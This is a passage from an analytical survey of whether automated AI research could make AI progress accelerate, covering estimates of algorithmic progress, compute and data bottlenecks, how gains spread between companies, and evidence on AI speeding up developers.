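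In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years did. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Without new hardware, software has to improve twice as much to achieve the same overall progress, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

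The first result depends less on returns than it may seem. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, six years of software progress would take nine months. Ten years of AI progress would take two and a half years at the same speed, so fitting it into one year would require a larger initial speedup or further acceleration. Someone who doubts that returns are above 1 could therefore still expect several years of progress in one, if AI took over enough of the research to produce the initial speedup.

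As with Tadepalli's simulations, the percentages reflect the ranges the modellers chose. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They got similar results when they assumed that AI took over the research gradually, and when they assumed that each new model took time to train.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency grows. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level fell to a third of its previous level each year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large collection of text. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain for the whole process of making a model. In February 2026, Ho gave a much higher figure for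 the whole process in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and Cunningham and colleagues report that figure as 10-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly the required computing power falls. They nearly agree, with halving times of six to eight months. The estimates are Ho's from 2024, a guess of about a fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one based on the falling price of using models that anyone can download. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Ho's estimate concerns training models and the price-based one concerns running them.

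Two other figures lie far outside this group. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year with training data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching an ability level that another model had already reached.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year. On that assumption, the rival figures imply very different returns.

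| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | The whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho in 2026 | The whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2.5 to 3.7 |

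The choice among these figures could reverse the conclusion that AI's feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that, with returns of 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual increase is about 9 percent per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that AI had made them about four times as productive. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and nothing else in the calculation changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated increase. That would still be weak evidence of a runaway, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity gains.

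Research effort may also now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the implied returns. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI estimated in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Such rapid changes also make it harder to justify assuming steady growth as AI starts to do more of the research.

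### What gets counted

Selection bias accounts for some of the disagreement. MIRI's estimate uses only record-setting models, those that needed less training compute than any earlier model to reach a given level. Records tend to fall when more people try to break them, even if nobody's methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach some test score varies by chance between 10 and 100 units. If two companies try in the first year, the better of them will need about 40 units on average. If another 20 try the next year, the record will fall to about 14. Efficiency would seem to have nearly tripled, even though methods hadn't improved.

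Missing data can push the estimate either way. Many leading companies do not reveal how much compute they use, so researchers have to guess or leave their models out. The fall in compute needed to reach a given level looks too steep if the first model on record to reach it used an unusually large amount, and too gentle if the most efficient recent models are missing. Catching up is also easier than being first, because a company can copy methods that others have shown to work. How quickly other companies catch up is therefore a poor guide to how fast the leading company's own research advances.

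The choice of fields creates a similar problem, because economists tend to measure returns in fields that were successful enough to attract researchers and leave good records. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that they chose their cases mainly by whether they could find matching data. Eth and Davidson cite a broad study of algorithms that shows how much progress can vary. On very large amounts of data, nearly half of the algorithm families had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. This selection matters less for language models, which have their own record of rapid progress, than for predictions about whatever methods eventually replace them.

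### The case for experiments

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from such records. Their own estimates for language models show why, since the result depended on how they measured research effort. Returns were above 1 when they counted published papers, but slightly below 1 when they used OpenAI's staff and computing power. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, because it took about two-thirds of the research budget, and assumed that algorithms improved threefold a year, which gives returns of about 0.96.

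Neither measure captures everything that contributed to the progress. Many language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision research, and OpenAI builds on the work of academics it does not employ. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so counting it would raise the estimated returns.

Fixed hardware makes a much larger difference. If compute provides two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut returns to a third and bring all their central estimates below 1. For the same reason, Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. The size of this reduction alone could determine whether progress accelerates, and it is hard to estimate from past data because staff and compute have grown together.

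Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the growth equation still applies when research effort rises by orders of magnitude within a few years. Economists developed it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that a company with enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This would show directly how much a shortage of compute slows discovery. Other experiments would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, and test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

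Ho's 2024 estimate implied that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other studies, they estimated that the remaining innovations added less than another 10-fold, for a total below 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Further tests indicated that much of the missing gain appears only in larger training runs.

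These experiments give better evidence of what particular algorithms contribute than a trend line does. But they measure only the growth in efficiency, and returns also depend on how much research it took to find those algorithms. Assigning computing budgets to researchers at random would help measure that, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking AI companies to try it. Because such trials are expensive, they suggested using AI systems in place of human researchers. A trial could give copies of the same model different computing budgets, so differences in talent would not affect the result. Their other suggestion was to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, though the managers could only guess.

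## What could hold back automated AI research

A gradualist can accept that millions of automated AI researchers are coming and still expect fairly ordinary progress, because AI research takes more than thinking. Companies also have to test ideas, find data and train the next model. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly bottlenecks hold back the rest. The newer gradualist case is mostly about the bottlenecks.

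### Experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. If thinking and experimental compute are substitutes, millions of AI researchers could manage with few experiments by choosing them more carefully. If they are complements, most of those researchers would be left waiting for experimental results, as in the economy of essential tasks that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe.

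Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows how much research effort grows when a company adds researchers but no compute, if both inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
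| 10,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

With σ at 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many researchers the company adds.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a company with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, the same condition as before. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If they did, a fixed human staff would already be enough to make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

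To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern when they used total research compute, and estimated σ at about 2.6.

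They then looked at how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

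The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the second calculation, the number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

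The two calculations differ mainly over whether researchers need large experiments. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect AI researchers to catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop uninformative runs early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. These are good reasons to think σ is above zero. But OpenAI was predicting how a design it had already chosen would perform, which is easier than discovering whether a new design is better.

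*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft by Cunningham (2025), argues that whether AI can help find good ideas depends on whether they follow a pattern. If the quality of each idea is independent of the others, only testing can find the good ones, and AI doesn't help. But if there is a pattern, a good enough thinker can skip many of the tests.

### Scale

Small experiments can also be misleading, because some of the best algorithms show their full value only in large training runs. In their study of past innovations, Gundlach and colleagues also compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level.

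Extrapolating this trend, they estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data cut it by another factor of 3.7 by 2023. Counted in doublings, the two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct.

Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from using a few discoveries on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which companies train the same modern design with more compute each year. The design's efficiency seems to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

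The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Leading models have many thousands of times more, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme rule:

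C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two.

| Algorithms, *A* | Training compute, *T* | Capability, *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 |

Doubling *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but a further tenfold increase adds nothing until the company gets more training compute. If AI progress worked like this, a company with fixed hardware would soon stop making progress, however good its AI researchers were.

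Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have larger computers. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many such methods remain undiscovered.

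Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the finding can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. If each new scale makes different algorithms worthwhile, companies that have just built much larger computers may have many unexplored ideas for AI to find. Past progress would then be weak evidence for or against an explosion.

Even so, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this limit on scale "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". It suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve the returns to research. Tadepalli's main estimate of those returns would then fall from 1.07 to about 0.5, well below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate already includes a cut of nearly this size.

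### Data

Researchers often credit better algorithms for any progress that extra compute can't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of this progress comes from better training data. Alibaba built its 2025 model Qwen3 in almost the same way as Meta built Llama 2 in 2023, yet Qwen3 is far better. Millidge thinks this is almost entirely because Qwen3 learned from more data, and because that data was much closer to the tasks people care about, such as mathematics and programming. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

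If AI progress depends on data from human experts, automated AI researchers can't speed it up just by thinking. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and demonstrate how to answer them. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply this data, each had revenue of about $1 billion when Millidge was writing. Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would be slow and expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

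Millidge based the argument mainly on experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, using designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

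This result supports Millidge, but only for small models on fairly easy tests. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn even from poor text. Many design improvements were also valuable because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. AI may still be able to speed up work on data. Researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that AI could try many ways of selecting data and measure which works best.

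AI would still need something to learn from once it surpasses the best human experts. Forethought expects it to create its own examples, by thinking for longer or by learning from the results of its own attempts. This would be harder than copying experts, so each step would take longer. But if every step takes longer by the same proportion, progress still accelerates. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months.

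The argument fails if good data keeps getting harder to produce. If the first improvement takes 12 months as before, but good data becomes 50 percent harder to produce with each one after that, the three improvements take 12, 13.5 and about 15 months. Forethought gives reasons to expect the handicap to stay constant, but no measurements. It also accepts that a lack of data could delay AI taking over AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but far fewer examples of good research judgement.

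### Time to train

Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months, but a company can shorten this by using a gain in efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The current training time seems to rule out a new generation every week.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI research. It assumes that AI has taken over the research and that software has to double in efficiency about five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling. The whole process therefore needs six doublings to reach twice its speed, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

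Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over the research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinite efficiency after 5 months if companies never have to retrain. It takes 10 months if training runs last 30 days at the start, and 16 months if they last 100 days. Retraining slows the acceleration in all of these simulations but doesn't stop it.

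This assumes that companies can keep training good models with less compute. A run that lasts half as long on the same chips uses half as much compute, which is a serious loss if the best algorithms need large runs. Under Cunningham and colleagues' extreme rule, better algorithms cannot make up for that loss once *A* exceeds *T*. Retraining time is therefore a minor obstacle by itself but could be a major one if large runs are also needed.

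### Growth spurts

AI may also improve some parts of a system much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*A* is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Suppose AI can improve only the second part, and both parts start with an efficiency of 2, so each uses half a unit of compute.

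| A₂ | Total cost | Overall efficiency, *A* | Gain from the latest doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.563 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.531 | 1.88 | 6% |

Doubling the second part's efficiency once makes the whole process a third more efficient, but further doublings can never make it twice as efficient, because the first part still uses half the original input. If AI makes these improvements quickly, progress surges and then stalls. During the surge, a company could easily mistake it for the start of runaway progress.

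Another spurt can begin if AI learns to improve the first part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many to test.

### Low-hanging apples

AI can also run out of improvements within a single problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples but pick them slowly. AI agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

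h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

- *h* is the share of apples within the AI's reach.
- *x_H* and *x_A* are spending on human and AI work.
- *r_H* and *r_A* are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of spending.

The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, which both AI and humans can reach, and the second is the apples left higher up, which only humans can reach. Suppose AI can reach 60 percent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as humans do, with *r_A* at 1 and *r_H* at 0.1.

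| Units of spending | Picked by AI alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% |

With these numbers, a company with a large budget should spend the first 2.6 units on AI and the rest on people. Each new generation of AI then brings a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace people can sustain. In the usual growth equation, by contrast, better AI speeds up research for as long as the company uses it.

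Agents did behave much like this in early 2026. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 as quickly as possible, competitors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, cut the time by 21 percent. Two improvements by AI systems, both standard programming techniques, saved about 1 percent each. Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together made training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking.

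METR found the same pattern when it measured progress against spending. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human work on the contest cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Agents were cheaper at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

This is good evidence that the agents of the time quickly ran out of improvements they could find. It is weaker evidence about later agents, because better AI can find improvements that earlier agents could not. In the apple-picking model, progress could accelerate on its own if the improvements found by one generation of AI enabled the next to find even more. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current generation's ability, which nobody has measured. The model also leaves out how much AI helps people find improvements themselves.

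### Narrow and broad abilities

AI could quickly get better at improving AI without getting much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to accelerate. Mathematics and programming could then advance very quickly while work whose results are hard to check improves slowly.

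Forethought expects the gains to spread, because methods of learning transfer better than trained models do. A model trained to play chess is bad at Go, but programs trained with the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images and sound. Forethought thinks that if AI found a method that could learn from as few examples as a person needs, companies could collect enough data for most other jobs within months.

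The examples are good evidence that such a method would be widely useful, but weaker evidence about whether AI with narrow abilities would discover it. People invented both methods, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become very good at measurable improvements while remaining much worse at major breakthroughs.

### Which limits could stop an acceleration

The limits differ in what they would do to a company with fixed hardware and in how far money could relax them.

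| Limit | Effect on an acceleration | What more revenue could do |
|---|---|---|
| Large experiments | Stops it if thinking cannot replace them | Buy more chips |
| Scale of training | Stops it if better algorithms need ever larger runs | Buy more chips |
| Data | Delays it, unless good data keeps getting harder to produce | Pay more experts |
| Retraining | Delays it | Shorten training runs with more chips |
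| Parts that AI cannot improve | Ends it until AI learns to improve them | Pay people to work on them |
| Narrow abilities | Can leave it running but delay its effects elsewhere | Pay for data on other kinds of work |

The compute shortages most likely to stop an acceleration are also the easiest to relieve with money. But a self-improvement loop that depends on new chips is slower, and money may not be enough to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An AI company that needs more and more hardware still depends on the rest of the economy, much as Hanson and Hall expected.

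## Whether the gains stay inside one firm

AI research could accelerate enormously without putting any one company far ahead, if everyone else's research accelerated too. Hanson argued in 2014 that a feedback loop gives a project little advantage if the loop works nearly as strongly outside the project as inside. The size of the advantage depends heavily on how close the two are. Suppose a company's discoveries make its own tools 20 percent better each round, and enough leaks out to make everyone else's 18 percent better. After ten rounds, the company's tools are only 18 percent better than everyone else's. If others gain only 10 percent a round, the company's tools end up 2.4 times as good as theirs.

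### The 2008 exchange on trading improvements

Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay where they were made, because researchers built their AI systems so differently. He imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Even two copies of one program would need a special language to exchange what they had learned separately. Someone writing a new chess program could get a database of old games, but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and plug it in.

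He thought the same obstacle applied to code, since an AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. He made an exception for AIs designed to share changes with others of the same family, and for general insights such as a new algorithm. But few algorithms came into wide use. He also thought that any AI able to understand and adopt another's algorithms could already do AI research, so a runaway would probably have started before such trading began.

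Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms, as when some early cars ran on steam, and then settle on a common one. Visionaries like to pursue their own designs, but commercial developers try much harder to follow standards, which let them build on one another's improvements. Hanson thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. He also thought AI would need a great deal of accumulated content, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

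Hanson was right about standards, since nearly all of today's leading language models are based on the transformer. Google invented it, and it was crucial for OpenAI's GPT models (Mora, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). Yudkowsky had asked whether AIs could trade algorithms with one another, but human engineers could do it for them by reading a paper and writing the code. Sharing even a few algorithms mattered, because the transformer and the better rule for dividing compute together account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and Google's laboratories published both.

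Hanson was less right about raw data. Developers do train a fairly simple design on enormous amounts of text, although that text contains much of the human knowledge he said an AI would have to inherit. Yudkowsky was right that developers cannot simply copy what one model has learned into a model with a different design. But language models all use ordinary text, so one model can learn a great deal from another's answers.

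### How improvements get out

Developers call this kind of learning "distillation". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not object to distillation itself, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

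Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this accusation, but other evidence suggests that the practice is common. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese developers were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

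Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not the methods that produced them, so a company that copies a rival's model still has to find the next improvement itself. This is easier if the copied model is good at AI research. A company also can't distil a model it can't query.

Some developers give away the models themselves. Meta let people download Llama 2, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen3. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, examine its design or train it further, without paying for the original training run.

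Researchers also take what they know to new employers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. They can't legally take code or training data with them, but they know which ideas worked and which failed. If progress depends on thousands of small insights, as Hanson believes, these moves may spread more of those insights than published papers do.

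However, hiring could become a less important way of sharing knowledge between companies as AI does more of the research. A rival can hire away the person who discovered a better training method, but not the copy of an AI model that discovered it. This difference from earlier toolmaking favours keeping the gains inside one company.

### What companies hold back

Companies may also share their most valuable discoveries less freely from now on than they did in the past. In 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research in order to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI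 Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The faster progress is, the further behind a given delay leaves a rival. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a firm with a six-month lead has algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency rises 100-fold every year, they are ten times as efficient. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which would make it more likely that one competitor wins everything.

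AI companies can also use their new models before anyone else. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the AI systems most relevant to automating research internally, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months, after three months of private use, and rivals do their research with the best model on sale. If each model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, the company's research is on average about 10 percent faster than its rivals'. If each model doubles the speed of research, the average advantage is 50 percent. A company that never released its best model would always have the full advantage, but would earn nothing from selling that model.

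### How a whole field can accelerate together

Sharing prevents one company from keeping all the gains, but it can also strengthen the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a "reproduction number", much like the one for an epidemic:

reproduction number = boost to research × share of the boost that reaches the next model ÷ how fast research gets harder

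Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI could make research 3 percent more productive, but half of this boost is lost in testing, training and deploying the next model. If the same improvement also makes further research 2 percent harder, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. Each gain then leads to a smaller one, and the loop eventually stops. If the company loses only a fifth of the boost, the number rises to 1.2 and the gains grow.

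An improvement at one company can also make research more productive at others. Suppose companies A and B each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each unit of improvement at one also leads to 0.4 units at the other in the next round. Company A then makes a discovery worth 10 units.

| Round | New gains at A without sharing | New gains at A with sharing | New gains at B with sharing | Total with sharing |
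|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 |

In the second round, A gets 0.7 × 7 from its own work and 0.4 × 4 from B's, for a total of 6.5. The two companies' combined gains grow by 10 percent every round, although each company's gains would shrink if it worked alone. A's lead over B in new gains falls from 3 units in the first round to less than 0.3 in the third. Gradualists would be right that the gains spread beyond one company, but wrong to conclude that the loop is too weak to accelerate progress.

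Burtsev's general method is to put all of these effects into a matrix and calculate its spectral radius, which is the factor by which gains throughout the field eventually grow in each round. For two companies that each have a reproduction number of 0.7, this is:

0.7 + √(effect of A on B × effect of B on A)

With both effects at 0.4, the result is 1.1. If A learns from B but keeps all of its own discoveries secret, A's effect on B is zero and the result falls to 0.7. Secrecy would help A stay ahead of B, but both companies' gains would shrink. Multi-sector growth models work similarly, with weak loops in software and chip design combining into a strong one.

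Delayed sharing weakens the loop less than permanent secrecy does. In Burtsev's model of a single organisation, a longer delay slows the growth of gains but doesn't change whether they grow. If the same is true between companies, DeepMind's six-month wait would slow a shared acceleration without preventing it, as long as the papers were still useful when they appeared.

Burtsev also simulated three laboratories that share little and three that share a lot. The leading closed laboratory starts with a reproduction number of 1, while all the open ones start below 1 and put in 20 percent less effort. The open group still gets from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group. These figures are only illustrations, because Burtsev chose how strongly the laboratories affect one another, which no one has measured for real companies. The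 model is good evidence that sharing could push a field over the threshold, but not that it has done so or soon will.

A company with a reproduction number above 1 would not need other companies, so its gains could grow in secret, as Yudkowsky feared. Chan and colleagues think the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power, but Burtsev's result suggests that this spread could also bring an acceleration closer.

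### The loop through money

In Burtsev's basic model, extra spending speeds up research without changing the reproduction number. That assumption is reasonable when the money comes from sources other than the AI. But if better AI brings in the money, spending rises with capability and becomes part of the feedback loop.

A successful business can use its earnings to grow. A company that makes better lathes sells more and can then afford more machines and designers. Likewise, an AI company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The company can use the chips to train a more capable model even if nobody finds a better algorithm. It can also use them to run more experiments and more AI researchers, which speeds up the search for better algorithms.

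The invented loop with a total elasticity of 0.7 shows how much difference this can make. Its elasticities were 0.5 from efficiency to capability, 0.8 from capability to discovery and 0.3 for the direct effect of past discoveries. Now suppose that:

- a 1 percent gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5 percent, and spending on chips rises in proportion to revenue
- 1 percent more training compute makes models 0.5 percent more capable
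- 1 percent more compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up discovery by 0.6 percent.

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, progress accelerates if the contributions of three loops add up to more than 1:

| Loop | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI does better research | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3) | 0.57 |
| Revenue buys training compute | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) | 0.21 |

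The research loop alone fizzles out, but the three loops together come to slightly more than 1. This acceleration is not strictly self-sustaining, because the amount of hardware grows. But revenue from AI pays for that growth, so a company could keep accelerating with the same number of human researchers for as long as it could find customers, chips and electricity.

The lathe company's loop is weaker because it has to spend its money on human designers, while the AI company can buy chips that do research themselves. Ordinary business growth can therefore strengthen the research loop, even though this kind of growth is not new.

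A company can also keep an advantage after the ideas have spread if it has more money to spend on compute. Any number of companies can use a published algorithm at once, but a chip can run only one company's experiments at a time. The company that earns the most from a discovery can buy the most compute to build on it, even if a competitor made the discovery.

Competition makes it harder for one firm to keep the gains. If every company adopts the same improvement, they may all have to cut their prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. Customers already seem to get a large share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate, based on online experiments, that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them. A company also needs revenue from selling its models to extend its technical lead, but selling a model gives rivals a chance to distil it,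 which can reduce that lead.

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of the money they spend still comes from investors. So for now, the loop depends more on what investors expect later models to earn than on what a better model earns. If those expectations fell, a company might have to buy fewer chips even while its models were improving. Investors can also spread the gains by owning parts of several companies. In 2008 Hanson suggested that rival AI projects could buy shares in one another, so that the losers of a race would still profit from the winner's success.

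## How much AI speeds up the work of AI developers

Models of the research loop depend on how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. In a METR note, two of the economists who developed the model of self-sustaining acceleration call this the most uncertain relationship in their model.

The direct evidence ranges from randomised trials with a few dozen programmers to company figures that outsiders can't check. The trials found anything from a slowdown to a modest speedup. Surveys put the gain at up to twofold, staff at Anthropic say fourfold, and counts of computer code suggest far more. The trials used older AI, which explains part of the difference. But the gains also tend to be larger where the measurement is less controlled, which is a reason to be most cautious about the largest figures.

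### Randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI for each of the 246 jobs. Most of those who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude models of the time.

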